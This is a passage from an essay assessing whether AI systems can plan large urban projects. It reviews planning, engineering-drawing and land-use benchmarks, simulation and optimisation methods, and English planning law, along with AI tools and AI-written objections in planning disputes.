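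| Transport | Deliver packages with several vehicles | 30 | 33 |
| Miconic | Carry passengers in a lift | 36 | 45 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes to their places on a grid | 15 | 22 |
| Rovers | Coordinate planetary rovers that take samples and send data | 16 | 31 |

Corrêa and colleagues observe that the models excel where the same pattern of actions repeats, as in Spanner and Childsnack. A city project looks more like the domains at the bottom of the table, such as Rovers and Sokoban. In Rovers, several machines work at once. In Sokoban, a box pushed into a corner is stuck there, much as a demolition can't be undone.

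Newer models rely less on meaningful names than older ones did. When Debnath and colleagues replaced every meaningful name in 40 Blocksworld problems with a meaningless token, the success rate of Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model, fell from 67.5% to 40%. The puzzles were otherwise unchanged, so the model had been relying partly on familiar words. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 14 of its 245 solved problems in a similar test. However, its reasoning showed that it often recognised a familiar puzzle, such as Sokoban, from the puzzle's structure.

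The models used far more computing power than the classical planners, which usually finish within seconds on a single processor core. This difference would matter for a lift controller, but it matters little for a town whose move has already cost tens of billions of kronor. A more serious limitation is that the tests counted any valid plan as a success and did not cover planning with durations or numerical quantities, both of which a construction schedule needs.

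### Quantities and disruptions

Numbers play a larger part in the game world of *HeroBench* (Anokhin, Khalikov and colleagues, 2025). The model has to defeat a monster or make an item, using a map of 70 locations and recipes in which some ingredients must be made first. To beat a monster, it has to calculate which combination of equipment would win the fight, work out what materials that equipment requires, and find a route between mines, workshops and smaller monsters. It then writes the entire plan in advance as a program and cannot correct mistakes along the way.

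xAI's Grok 4 solved 91.7% of 180 problems across nine levels of difficulty, while GPT-5 solved 83.9% and GPT-4.1 solved 31.7%. Problems in a tenth level required an average of 937 actions. The character also had to build up its skills, and the description included tempting equipment that was impossible to make. Grok 4 still solved 65% of these problems, but GPT-5 solved only 20% and OpenAI's o3 solved none. The models date from 2025, so these scores are more useful for understanding what makes planning difficult than for judging current systems.

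Most failures of the stronger models began with the choice of equipment. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, failed 22% of the problems only because it chose the wrong equipment, and 1% only because it made errors in carrying out a sound choice. The equivalent error in a town would be to schedule the construction of a pumping station perfectly but make the station too small.

*HeroBench* also gives some evidence that hierarchical planning can help a weak planner. Anokhin and colleagues had a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, split the task into large steps and then into actions, while a second agent criticised each stage. Success on third-level problems rose from 15% for the model alone to 60%. A more elaborate arrangement with additional specialist agents succeeded on only 10%.

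*REALM-Bench* (Geng and Chang, 2025) has eleven problems closer to everyday logistics, from a campus tour to disaster relief. Testers can make them harder by adding parallel jobs, dependencies or disruptions. In one problem, three cars with two passenger seats each are available to get four people to Boston's airport on time. GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 both used all three cars and 123 kilometres of driving, while the best plan uses two cars and 87 kilometres. Both plans get everyone there on time, so a test that checked only deadlines would not have shown that the models' routes were 41% longer.

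In another problem, about a family dinner, a father learns at 10 a.m. that his flight, due at 1 p.m., will land at 4 p.m. According to Geng and Chang, systems based on the language models of the time changed the plan only at 1 p.m., wasting three hours' notice. A revised forecast of ground damage in Kiruna is likewise valuable because it gives years of warning. *SagaLLM* (2025) describes a related fault in models of that period, which often focused on recent information and neglected constraints from earlier in the task.

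The *REALM-Bench* problem most like a city project is the construction of a data centre in 15 months. The builder orders processors from two suppliers, installs power and cooling before the network, tests each cluster, and allows for earthquakes and typhoons that delay deliveries. It is easy to make mistakes in a benchmark of this sort. This problem's description specifies a million processors, or 20 clusters, but its summary table specifies 100,000, or two clusters. The benchmark also lacks tools for carrying out the plans, so *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) had to build its own before using it.

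### Calling a solver or writing code

Many of these tests made the model do the whole search in its own reasoning. An agent can instead use other software for the search. For the airport problem, it could write a short program that tries all 3⁴ = 81 ways of assigning four passengers to three cars, along with the possible pick-up orders, and finds the 87-kilometre plan. For 20 facilities, it could write the swapping search described above.

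A language model can also write the problem in PDDL and call a classical planner. In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026), the model writes a minimal description from what it first observes, corrects errors in it, and extends it as it observes more. The advantage is that a sound planner returns only plans that are valid for the description it receives. In tests by Debnath and colleagues, the planner solved every sampled problem, though they had kept only problems that a simple search could handle.

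This division of labour makes Premise 1 fairly plausible for a town, because the model doesn't have to search better than a specialised program, and the program only has to find a good enough plan. However, *TESS* (2026) observes that most combinations of language models and classical planners still handle only small problems and struggle when there are many objects. A town has thousands of buildings and pipes, so the agent would have to divide the project before calling a solver on any part of it.

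*TESS* also notes that classical planners depend heavily on experts to write their descriptions. If a language model writes the description instead, anything it omits can make the plan wrong. For example, if it omits the requirement that the bus leave before the street closes, the solver will return a three-step plan to close the street, replace the main, and reopen the street. This plan is valid for that description and shorter than the correct one, and a checking program that used the same description would accept it. More computing power would not reveal the mistake, because the description does not include the fact that a bus runs down the street.

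## Planning from physical knowledge

A planner can only take account of a bus route if it knows that the bus is there. Premise 2 of the feasibility argument was that the planner can obtain the physical facts and model them. Replacing a water main, for example, requires:

- General knowledge. Water pipes in a cold town must lie deep enough not to freeze, and a sewer should run downhill wherever possible.
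- Simulation. The planner must calculate whether the new main would still supply the houses at the top of the hill when everyone showers in the morning.
- Site data. The planner must know which pipes, cables and soils lie under this particular street.

Textbooks contain the general knowledge, and engineers already have software for the simulations. Site data is harder to get because reading and calculation can't reveal an oil tank that nobody mapped.

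### Engineering knowledge

Language models have learned much of what is in the textbooks. *Urban planning in the era of large language models* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on qualification exams for planners. The largest version outperformed the top 10% of human planners on difficult questions about planning concepts. Brooks's warning about exams applies here too, so tests on real engineering documents are more informative.

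*CivilCADBench* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a test based on the construction drawings of real bridges and tunnels. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 93 to 95% of questions about the drawings correctly. When it had to redraw a printed page as an editable file, it scored an average of 91 out of 100. It did worse at organising the file. Engineers sort the lines of a drawing into layers, such as reinforcement or dimensions, so that they can edit all lines of one kind together. Of the points that GPT-6 Astra drew in the right place, only 62% were on the right layer.

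In the 19 hardest tasks, which involved design, the model received an existing sheet and a changed dimension, such as a slab that widens from 325 to 350 centimetres, and had to produce the new sheet. GPT-6 Astra got 48% of the changed values right, and GPT-6.1 Sol, another OpenAI model, got 49%. Both would have scored higher overall by returning the old sheet unchanged.

In one of these tasks, a steel bar in a bridge support grew from 3,430 to 5,042 millimetres, which affected the number, length and total weight of other bars. GPT-6 Astra updated some of these values correctly, but it calculated a length of 7,902 millimetres for one bar where the designer had 8,712, and left another bar unchanged, so all the totals were wrong. The two models usually recognised which values were out of date, and removed more than 80% of them. They made mistakes when calculating the replacements, even though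 they could write and run their own programs. Widening a street similarly affects drains, lamp posts, land purchases and the budget.

*CivilCADBench* compares the model's file with the designer's and doesn't check whether the structure would stand up. *DrafterBench* (2025), an earlier set of 1,920 drawing revisions, grades the commands a model issues instead of the resulting drawing.

Architects increasingly work with building models, three-dimensional files that also record what each object is and how it relates to the others. Moving a window in such a file means moving the hole in the wall too. *BIM-Edit* (Nithyanantham, Kujat and colleagues, 2026) gave seven language models 324 edits to make. The best, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, averaged 49.5 out of 100, and none completed more than 3.4% of the edits perfectly. Gemini scored 69 for the shape and position of objects but only 38 for the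 relations between them. All seven language models are older than GPT-6 Astra, so these scores probably understate what current systems can do.

Cost estimates start with a count of materials. Chicelli, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff-H1*, tested this on the drawings of 10 real housing projects, which needed 1,348 main items. Many of the quantities do not appear on the drawings. To work out how many studs a wall needs, for example, an estimator has to know that builders place them 16 inches apart. The score combines coverage, the share of items the estimator found, with precision, the share of those items whose quantity was within 25% of the approved figure:

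score = coverage^0.4 × precision^0.6

| Estimator | Coverage | Precision | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best general-purpose agent | – | – | about 61 |
| Professional estimators | 65.5% | 87.9% | 77.6 |
| Handoff's own system | 86.1% | 78.8% | 81.6 |

The result suggests that specialised tools can make up for much of what a general model lacks, although Handoff both built the benchmark and sells the winning system. That system uses separate vision models to count and measure objects, a library of building conventions, and a final check against the drawings. The test covers only quantities, so a city's estimator would still have to forecast prices and wages for years ahead. It also counts a quantity as correct if it is off by up to 25%, which is generous for a budget.

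Scheduling construction requires similar background knowledge, for example that concrete needs time to harden before anyone builds on it. *SCHEDBench* (2026) restates classic scheduling problems in everyday language. The text states the requirements, such as which machine an operation must run on and for how long, so the model doesn't have to supply them from its own knowledge.

### Simulating a proposed design

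A planner who knows that narrow pipes lose more pressure still has to work out how much more. For a given length and flow, the loss is roughly proportional to 1/D⁵, where D is the pipe's inner diameter. If deposits reduce that diameter by 10%, the pipe loses about 1.7 times as much pressure (1/0.9⁵) at the same flow. A town's pipes also form loops, so changing one pipe alters the flow in others. Simulation software finds the flows at which the water entering each junction equals the water leaving it and the pressure losses around every loop balance.

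Traffic software estimates the trips between each pair of districts, sends them along the quickest routes, recalculates how long those routes take with that much traffic, and repeats until the routes settle. Engineers model a building or a body of rock by dividing it into many small pieces and calculating how forces pass from one to the next.

An AI planner can call these programs, just as it can call a solver. It has to choose the right program, enter sensible values and pass results from one program to another. For example, closing a street for a new water main changes the input to the traffic model. Zheng, Xu and colleagues note that planners have usually evaluated a plan after construction, when little can be improved. They propose testing plans beforehand in a "digital twin", a detailed computer model of the city.

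AI systems already run parts of real or simulated networks. *Large Language Model Powered Intelligent Urban Agents* (Han, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes programs that time traffic signals, and one that shuts valves and opens hydrants to contain polluted water. Such programs operate networks that someone else laid out, and they often fail in situations unlike those they were trained on.

*Buildrix* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that agents can do an engineer's modelling work. It collects eight projects that building engineers had already completed, with deliverables that include energy forecasts, schedules for controlling equipment, and models calibrated to match measurements. Agents averaged 78 points out of 100 and the engineers 84. The average agent run took nine minutes and cost $0.58, while the engineers reported between 8 and 160 hours of work. At that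 price a planner could run hundreds of variants. But eight projects is a small sample, and each concerns buildings, not a whole district.

Agents did much better when the request was structured. They averaged 75 points and succeeded in 76% of runs, compared with 27 points and 5% when they received the engineers' own first description of the job. The structured request specified the goal, data, software, output files and scoring rules, so part of the improvement may have come from telling the agents how they would be scored. Adding the engineers' practical tips did not consistently help and sometimes made the results worse.

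If a person has to write the structured request, the AI is not doing the planning end to end. But in *Buildrix*, a language model found the gaps in each description and questioned the engineer until it had filled them. An AI planner could question a town's officials in the same way.

### Turning a layout into an optimisation problem

Simulation tells a planner how one design would perform. To compare thousands of designs, researchers turn the layout into an optimisation problem:

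1. They represent the city as a graph, which is a set of points (nodes) joined by lines (edges). A node might be a plot of land or a road junction, and an edge might be a road.
2. They list the candidates, such as "build a school on plot 12" or "connect these two junctions".
3. They write down the constraints, such as the budget or a rule against using one plot twice.
4. They choose a formula that gives every plan a score.
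5. A program searches for the set of candidates that meets all the constraints and has the highest score.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CityPlanner*, use the following formula for choosing what to build on vacant plots:

score = 0.6R + 0.3A − 0.2C − V

R measures how well the plan matches the list of facilities the city asked for. A is the share of demand that the facilities serve, C is the relative cost, and V is a penalty for breaking rules.

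Suppose a town wants a school, a clinic and a park on three of five vacant plots, which allows 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 layouts. One layout provides all three facilities (R = 1), serves 70% of demand and uses 80% of the budget. If C is the share of the budget spent, this layout scores 0.6 + 0.21 − 0.16 = 0.65. Another also provides all three and serves 80% of demand, but it uses the whole budget and scores 0.6 + 0.24 − 0.2 = 0.64. The program therefore ranks the cheaper layout higher. Whoever chose the weights decided, before the search began, that spending another 10% of the budget is worthwhile only if it serves at least another 6.7% of demand.

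Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2023) at Tsinghua University in Beijing applied this approach to whole neighbourhoods in *Spatial planning of urban communities via deep reinforcement learning*. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and learns from the resulting scores. They represented each neighbourhood as a graph whose nodes are blocks of land, road segments or plot boundaries, and junctions. An edge joins any two of these that touch, so the graph can describe irregular blocks as easily as a square grid.

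The program places one facility at a time by choosing a vacant block and a junction beside it. Fixed rules determine the size and shape of the plot. The order is also fixed, with hospitals and schools first because they depend most on roads, and open space last. In a second stage, the program turns some boundaries between plots into roads. A typical plan takes 100 steps with up to 4,000 options at each, or about 10³⁶⁰ possible sequences, so the program has to learn which placements are worth trying.

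It receives a score only at the end of each stage. The land-use score combines how many kinds of facility residents can reach within a 15-minute walk or cycle ride (service) with how much of the area is served by parks and green space (ecology). The road score combines the density and connectivity of the network.

Zheng, Lin and colleagues then compared the program with eight professional planners on two existing Beijing neighbourhoods of about four square kilometres each. The roads and housing stayed in place, and everything else could move. In one neighbourhood the program beat the best human by 13.6% on service and 15.4% on ecology. The researchers also showed 100 designers ten pairs of plans, each with one by a person and one by the program, without telling them which was which. For most pairs the designers had no clear preference, but for two of them 76 and 85 of the designers chose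 the program's plan.

The comparison favoured the program, which had practised on about a million plans for each neighbourhood with the same scoring formula that decided the contest. The human designers needed only 50 to 100 minutes for a plan. The exercise also left out land ownership, public rights of way and hundreds of planning rules. Zheng, Lin and colleagues think the program could follow such rules if forbidden placements were blocked, and they present it as an assistant to human planners.

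### Building, scoring and improving a plan

The Tsinghua program was built for one kind of problem, and a different one would require a new design. CityPlanner, from Beihang University in Beijing, is a language-model agent that handles several kinds in the same way. Its makers took public map data from OpenStreetMap and selected 1,890 densely built areas in China, each about 3.3 by 2.6 kilometres. They set three problems in each area, or 5,670 in total:

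- Land allocation. The agent decides which facilities to put on which plots.
- Road construction. It chooses new road segments that connect separate groups of homes, and then tries to shorten the distances between them.
- Station placement. It chooses sites for charging electric cars and the number of slow, medium and fast chargers at each.

The agent works in a sandbox, a closed set of folders where it can read files and run programs. It reads the map, the candidates and the constraints, and writes a first plan as a list of candidates. Software called a program evaluator then checks whether the plan meets the fixed constraints, scores it, and reports the result and any broken rules. The agent revises the plan and submits it again. The system keeps a revision only if it is better than the previous best, and stops after three rounds without improvement.

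This loop matters more than the language model's unaided judgement. Zhang and colleagues gave the problems to a DeepSeek model that had no special training. When it could reason in text but not run programs, 22% of its land plans, 28% of its road plans and 17% of its station plans met the constraints. When it could run programs in the sandbox, those figures rose to 96%, 100% and 98%. A model that writes a plan without running programs can easily exceed a budget or choose the same plot twice, and an evaluator detects such mistakes at once.

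The full CityPlanner system uses a small language model that the researchers trained separately to build plans and to improve them. They compared the system with other methods, including three older search heuristics. The table gives the average scores, where higher is better.

| Problem | Size | CityPlanner | Best older heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land allocation | Small | 0.402 | 0.396 |
| Land allocation | Medium | 0.459 | 0.456 |
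| Land allocation | Large | 0.451 | 0.451 |
| Road construction | Small | 0.609 | 0.717 |
| Road construction | Medium | 0.735 | 0.729 |
| Road construction | Large | 0.704 | 0.690 |
| Station placement | Small | 0.612 | 0.610 |
| Station placement | Medium | 0.462 | 0.437 |
| Station placement | Large | 0.397 | 0.392 |

Zhang and colleagues report that CityPlanner had the best result in eight of the nine settings, counting a tie on large land-allocation problems. In the other seven, its lead was smaller than the standard deviation of its scores. The older method was clearly better on small road problems.

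CityPlanner's main advantage is that it handles many kinds of task fairly well. The heuristic that did best on roads scored only 0.02 on large station problems, and programmers have to adapt such methods to each new kind of task. A city plan contains many kinds of task, so an agent with this range is useful, especially if it can also call the best heuristic for each.

### What the scores leave out

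A CityPlanner solution is a list of things to build, with no dates. The score includes construction costs but not maintenance or borrowing costs in later years, and it doesn't depend on whether a new road opens before or after the old one closes. In Kiruna, where the new town has to be built before the old one is dismantled, a plan without phasing would be of little use.

The data contain no land-ownership records, so a plot whose owner refuses to sell looks the same as one the city already owns. The score does not include political support. The agent also chooses from candidates that the researchers' software prepared in advance. The hospital in Kiruna depended on a new driveway for a golf club, which would not have been among those candidates.

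A fuller formula can cover more of these concerns, but it also raises the question of what to compare the results with. *Intelli-Planner* (Yong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) combines reinforcement learning with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, to assign uses to 34 plots in Beijing, 52 in Chicago and 57 in Madrid. GPT-3.5 first sets targets, such as how much of the area should be parkland, and then suggests suitable uses for each plot, which makes the learning program more likely to choose them. The score adds up measures of service, ecology, economy, equity (whether some homes are much further than others from schools and hospitals) and the satisfaction of residents, developers and officials, all played by GPT-3.5.

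| Total score | Beijing | Chicago | Madrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing land use | 2.51 | 3.20 | 3.21 |
| Random assignment | 2.59 | 3.36 | 3.58 |
| Best competing method | 3.44 | 4.14 | 3.99 |
| Intelli-Planner | 3.63 | 4.21 | 4.08 |

Yong and colleagues treat the existing land use as the work of human planners, and Intelli-Planner beat it by 27 to 45%. Random assignment also beat it in all three cities, though by a smaller margin, so the existing layout is a poor measure of human skill. It developed over decades for other purposes, and no planner designed it to meet the targets that GPT-3.5 had just set. Intelli-Planner's lead of 2 to 5% over the best competing method is better evidence that the system works.

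None of these studies has compared an AI system with a skilled team doing its normal job. According to Yong and colleagues, a planning project for New York's Greenwich Village might occupy about 30 people for six months to a year. That is 15 to 30 person-years, whereas the planners in the Tsinghua experiment needed about an hour. Much of the additional time is spent on work that these scores don't measure, such as finding out what is on the site.

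### Facts that nobody has recorded

OpenStreetMap often had no land-use label for the plots that Yong and colleagues needed, so they inferred the use from nearby buildings and businesses. Conditions below ground are harder to infer. A sceptic can object to Premise 2 that the decisive facts about an old town are often undocumented. An abandoned pipe may cross the site of the new school, or loose fill may cover soft clay where the plan puts a block of flats. An AI system can't learn about either from engineering textbooks, and if it simulates the wrong soil, its results will be wrong, however precise they are.

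The records that do exist may be hard to use. *CivilCADBench* points out that engineers who repair an old structure often have only printed drawings and must rebuild the editable file from them. Better software would not always make up for missing information. LKAB revised its forecast of the damage in Kiruna because it had learned more about the ore body, and even an excellent model of how the rock moves would have been wrong without those findings.

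A planner that lacks information can send surveyors, order trial pits and soil samples, or have a crew run a camera through a sewer. It can also calculate which of these investigations are worth the money.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that an old oil tank lies under the school site. Finding it during construction would cost 20 million kronor, while finding it beforehand would require a redesign costing 2 million. A survey costs 200,000 kronor. Without a survey, the expected cost is 0.1 × 20 = 2 million. With a survey that always finds the tank, it is 0.2 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.4 million. Even if the survey missed one tank in five, the expected cost would be 0.2 + 0.08 × 2 + 0.02 × 20 = 0.76 million. A perfect survey is worthwhile as long as the chance of a tank is above about 1.1%.

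The planner can also prepare for what the survey might miss. It can reserve a wider strip of land than a pipe needs, set money aside, or choose foundations that work on either clay or gravel. Kiruna's mine city park serves a similar purpose.

This reply has limits. The calculation works only for a danger the planner has thought of, and someone has to estimate its probability. Surveyors may need an owner's permission to dig. Some measurements, such as how fast the ground is moving, also take years, and more computing power doesn't speed them up. An AI system that could write a plan in a week might therefore have to wait as long as a human team for the data.

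Human planners face the same gaps, however, and Premise 2 requires only that an AI system handle them as well as a skilled team does. The team may have one advantage, which is that its colleagues remember where the old pipes run, while an AI planner would have to interview them to find out.

Existing layout benchmarks do not test any of this, because they give the planner all its data at the start. A city-scale test could hide the soil and pipe records, charge the planner for each survey it orders, and reveal only what that survey would find. A planner that never ordered a trial pit might then build over the oil tank, even if its layout was otherwise excellent.

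## Planning from legal knowledge

A trial pit can reveal an oil tank, but no survey can reveal how a planning inspector will rule next year. Premise 3 of the feasibility argument was that the planner can know the law and satisfy it. This involves:

- Knowledge. The planner has to find the rules that apply to a site and state them correctly.
- Prediction. It has to judge how officials and courts will apply those rules to this project.
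- Authority. Somebody needs the legal power to grant permission, or the professional licence to sign the drawings.

Only knowledge and prediction are abilities. The best planning lawyer in the country cannot grant planning permission either.

### Replacing a main road with homes and a tram line

Suppose an English council wants to close a kilometre of main road, run a tram line along part of the land and build 400 flats on the rest. England has no zoning in the usual sense. A local plan describes what the council wants on each site, but most projects still need their own planning permission, and the council may depart from the plan for good reasons. The tram line needs a separate order from the transport secretary under the Transport and Works Act 1992. It can also close the road and allow the purchase of land from unwilling owners.

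The table sorts some of the questions that arise at each stage by how someone could answer them.

| Stage | Mechanical check | Interpretation | Official's discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning permission (in place of zoning) | Is the application complete, and which protected trees are on the site? | Would traffic from the closed road have a "severe" effect elsewhere? | Do the new homes justify departing from the local plan? |
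| Environmental review | Does the housing exceed 150 homes or 5 hectares? | Is the project likely to have "significant" effects on the environment? | Do its benefits outweigh those effects? |
| Building code | Is a staircase inside a home steeper than 42 degrees? | Does the design make "reasonable provision" for access? | Is an unusual design as safe as the one in official guidance? |
| Compulsory purchase | Did every owner receive notice in time? | Does the tram line really need this plot? | Is there a "compelling case in the public interest"? |
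| Procurement | Is the contract large enough for the full tendering rules to apply? | Do the award criteria treat bidders equally? | How many marks does each bid deserve for quality? |
| Appeal | Did the applicant file before the deadline? | Did the council misread a policy? | Does the inspector weigh the arguments differently? |

A mechanical check often leads to a question that requires judgement. For example, the 400 flats exceed the threshold of 150 homes, but this only means the council must consider whether the effects would be significant.

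Applicants can appeal to a planning inspector against a refusal, a condition or a delay (usually of more than eight weeks), according to the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Pendle Borough Council (25 019 429)*. Opponents of a project have no such appeal and must persuade a court that the decision was unlawful.

Traffic from the closed road will move to other roads, and whether the effects there count as "severe" could decide the project. Mondaq's *Infrastructure Planning Blog 70* describes a recent dispute over that word. A developer wanted to build up to 140,000 square metres of business space near a motorway junction at Banbury. National policy at the time allowed refusal on traffic grounds only if the project was unsafe or its remaining effects on the road network were severe. The inspector found that congestion would be significant but not severe, yet dismissed the appeal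 mainly because of that congestion. In 2026 the High Court ruled that the dismissal was unlawful.

A planner who knew the policy perfectly would have expected the developer to win the appeal, but the developer lost, and the result changed only when the court intervened. Predicting a decision therefore takes a different skill from knowing the rule, even when the rule is a single published sentence.

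The rules also change while a project is under way. According to Mondaq's *Project Nutcracker*, the Planning and Infrastructure Act 2025 abolished the duties to consult and to write a preliminary environmental report before applying for consent for nationally significant infrastructure. A minister estimated that the change to consultation could save up to 12 months. A planner who expected the same saving on the tram line would be wrong, because tram orders under the 1992 Act never carried that consultation duty. A smaller change does affect the tram line. From the end of December 2026, the government will start withdrawing the template for such orders and moving their drafting to new software.

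### What language models know of planning law

Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *UrbanPlanBench*, gave 25 language models 300 multiple-choice questions based on China's qualification exam for planners. A third of the questions covered management and regulations. The models averaged 34.5% on these, compared with 44.2% on professional knowledge such as transport and economics. Random guessing would score 20.8%. Human candidates need 60% in every subject, and about a tenth pass each year. The largest Qwen2 model was the only one to pass, with 64% on regulations.

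The models are old, but their results still show that a high score on one country's law is weak evidence of how well a model knows another's. On regulations, the models trained mainly on English averaged 27% and the Chinese models 46%, while the gap was much smaller in the other two subjects. The two countries' permits have little in common, although traffic behaves similarly in both.

Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?*, found an even larger gap for one model. They wrote 405 questions in an American and a Chinese version, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 91% on the American version and 47% on the Chinese one. Across 25 mostly small models, the average score on law and institutions fell from 93% when the model only had to recognise a true statement to 76% when it had to apply its knowledge to a case.

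Deng and colleagues link this drop to "regulatory hallucination", in which a model invents a requirement by blending rules from different places or periods. In their main example, a very small model merely wrongly accepted a statement about the development of Chinese towns. The format also changed from multiple choice to open scenarios, which could explain part of the drop. Deng and colleagues conclude that language models have a "persistent incapacity" to interpret local regulations. That is a strong conclusion to draw from small models, and they expect the leading ones to score higher.

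Both tests mostly measure what a model remembers. A working planner looks the rule up, though that doesn't solve everything. *PlanGPT* (Zhu, Chen and Zhang, 2025) describes a system that searches planning documents and government websites before answering. The system extracted key figures and requirements with 65% accuracy, but was only 41% accurate at assessing planning texts, which requires judgement about what the text means. The underlying model was small, so a current system would probably do better at both.

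### Invented cases

Invented precedents like those Brooks mentioned have also appeared in planning disputes. White, in a local forum's summary of a November 2025 Guardian article, reports that some AI-written planning objections cited court cases and appeal decisions that did not exist. The barrister Matthew Lee, in *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority*, counts at least 38 British rulings, across all areas of law, that involve material invented by AI. People without a lawyer were responsible in 21 of them and lawyers in 10.

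In response, the High Court held in *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey*, a 2025 housing case, that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources. The Upper Tribunal, which hears immigration appeals, went further after fictitious citations rose in late 2025. According to its decision in *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, lawyers who apply for judicial review must now confirm that each case they cite exists, that a reader can find it from the citation, and that it supports the point they cite it for.

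Software can confirm that a case exists by searching a database, just as a program evaluator can confirm that a land-use plan stays within budget. An AI planner with access to the official records should therefore not cite invented cases. It is harder to confirm that a real case supports the point it is cited for, because somebody has to read the judgment and compare it with the facts of the project.

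### Tools already in use

Planning offices have begun to automate the first column of the table. *Better prepared applications less avoidable rework* (2026), from Planning Portal, the website that handles planning applications in England, reports that many of the mistakes that make applications invalid recur year after year. Software can catch these mistakes before applicants submit. Planetizen's *When AI goes rogue* reports that Honolulu requires applicants for most residential projects to check their plans with an AI tool called CivCheck before they request a permit.

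Other tools collect the rules themselves. English councils keep many old planning records as scans, some with handwritten notes, so a planner may not know that a decades-old restriction covers part of the main road. The government's Extract tool turns these records and their maps into searchable data. In trials at three councils, Extract took three minutes per record, while staff typically took one to two hours, according to the UK government's *PM unveils AI breakthrough to slash planning delays* (2025). Every council in England can now use the tool. MHCLG Digital's *Extract is here AI powered planning data for every council in England* (2026) reports that one council found no errors in a small sample.

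PlanAssist, which Google DeepMind is developing with the government, works on whole applications. It proceeds in five steps:

1. It checks that the applicant has supplied all the documents and drawings.
2. It looks up restrictions on the site, such as orders that protect trees.
3. It compares the proposal with local and national policies.
4. It looks for objections from neighbours.
5. It drafts a report with references, which a planning officer can edit before deciding.

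Larter and Thacker report in *Speeding up planning decisions with AI* (2026) that the tool cut the time needed to assess household applications by up to 58%. Officers approved more than 70% of the tool's reports without changes, according to company figures in OKdiario's *Un 58 % menos de tiempo y más del 70 %*. Three councils took part in the trials, and another 12 are joining for a year of work on live applications.

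These figures are good evidence that AI can combine mechanical checks with some interpretation, since writing a report on a loft conversion requires judging whether the design complies with policy. But the evidence covers only small projects. Household applications make up almost 70% of the total, and officers have seen thousands of conservatories and extensions but few tram lines. An unchanged report shows only that an officer accepted it, and a busy officer may overlook a mistake.

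### Predicting the decision

None of these exams or tools measures how well AI predicts decisions on large projects. These decisions are hard to predict partly because councils have discretion, so more than one answer can be lawful. A court reviewing a planning decision usually asks whether the council followed the law and reached a decision that a reasonable council could reach, not whether the court would have decided the same way. One council could therefore approve a tram project that another would reject, and a court could uphold either decision.

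Even legal questions can depend on the details of a case. Before councillors vote on a project, an officer writes them a report on the relevant policies. Russell-Cooke's *Judicial review insights hot topics part 3 false or misleading statements* compares two disputes over policies left out of such reports. In one, the court overturned a permission because the omitted policies were stricter than those in the report and might have changed the vote. In the other, the court held that the report didn't have to set out every relevant national policy.

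An AI planner could avoid the first problem by listing every policy, which would take it almost no effort. But a 300-page report would burden the councillors and residents who have to read it, so a good planner has to predict which omissions a court would regard as serious.

The ability to predict is easy to measure in principle. Testers could give a system the files from appeals that inspectors decided after its training ended, and have it estimate each appeal's chance of success. One common score is the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. A system that gives an appeal an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the appeal succeeds and 0.8² = 0.64 if it fails. Always answering 50% scores 0.25. Planning lawyers could make estimates for the same appeals to show whether the system predicts as well as a skilled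 team.

### Opponents who use AI

Opponents of a plan read it and look for weaknesses, whereas a pipe behaves the same whether or not an engineer has calculated the flow through it. AI has made those weaknesses much easier to find. *How AI is slowing down the planning system* describes a resident who had ChatGPT draft an objection and then asked whether there was anything else to add. The reply listed flood risk, heritage, community identity and the combined effect of development, none of which had apparently worried the resident before.

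As a result, most complaints to British councils, including planning objections, have grown from about two pages to around 20. Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026) attributes this estimate to Deborah Evans, head of an association of council lawyers, who adds that some complaints cite foreign or invented law. If 300 people object to the tram line, officers might have 6,000 pages to read instead of 600.

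AI-written submissions held up wind farm planning in the Estonian municipality of Põhja-Pärnumaa. Officials there must respond to people's opinions before they can proceed, and they suddenly had hundreds of AI-generated questions to answer, according to ERR News' *Courts, local government being inundated with sometimes comedic AI-generated submissions*. The head of the municipality said it was no longer a fair fight if someone's goal was to derail a project.

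Some objectors are not real. In *Councils need to prepare for objection letters from neighbours that don’t exist*, Murray reports that a property executive pleaded guilty to using AI to write objections to a London nightclub in the names of invented neighbours. A planning lawyer became suspicious and ran the letters through an AI detector, and police then traced them to the executive.

Haycock (2026), in *AI In Planning Casework*, observes that inspectors are unlikely to give much weight to 100 poor arguments, while a single good one can change the decision. The danger to a plan is that AI helps an opponent find that argument. An AI planner can prepare by generating objections to its own draft and fixing the serious problems before others find them. AI can also help officials sort consultation responses. MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026)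 describes pilots of this that the housing ministry has already run.

The contest doesn't clearly favour either side, but it raises the standard a plan has to meet. A traffic study that was good enough when objectors had two pages and no expert help may not be good enough against an opponent who can check every assumption in it. A legal exam with fixed questions can't measure how a planner copes with such an opponent, because the questions don't change in response to the planner's answers.

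### Words like "reasonable"

A sceptic can argue that open-ended legal terms make end-to-end planning impossible. The law requires a building to make "reasonable provision" for access, but no text specifies what is reasonable for a particular block of flats. An official or a judge rules on that after seeing the design. The same is true of "severe", "significant" and "compelling". If nobody can know whether a plan satisfies the law until that ruling, then no planner can produce a plan that is certain to comply, however much law it has read.

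One response is to make the terms more precise. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand treated carelessness as a comparison of costs. On this view, someone who omits a precaution acts unreasonably if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it and L is the loss the accident would cause. Suppose a barrier at a tram crossing costs £50,000 and would prevent an accident that has a 1% chance of happening and would cost £10 million. The expected loss is £100,000, so leaving out the barrier would be unreasonable. The formula helps with some safety questions, but it needs a price for every loss, and an English official who judges access to a building is not bound to use it.

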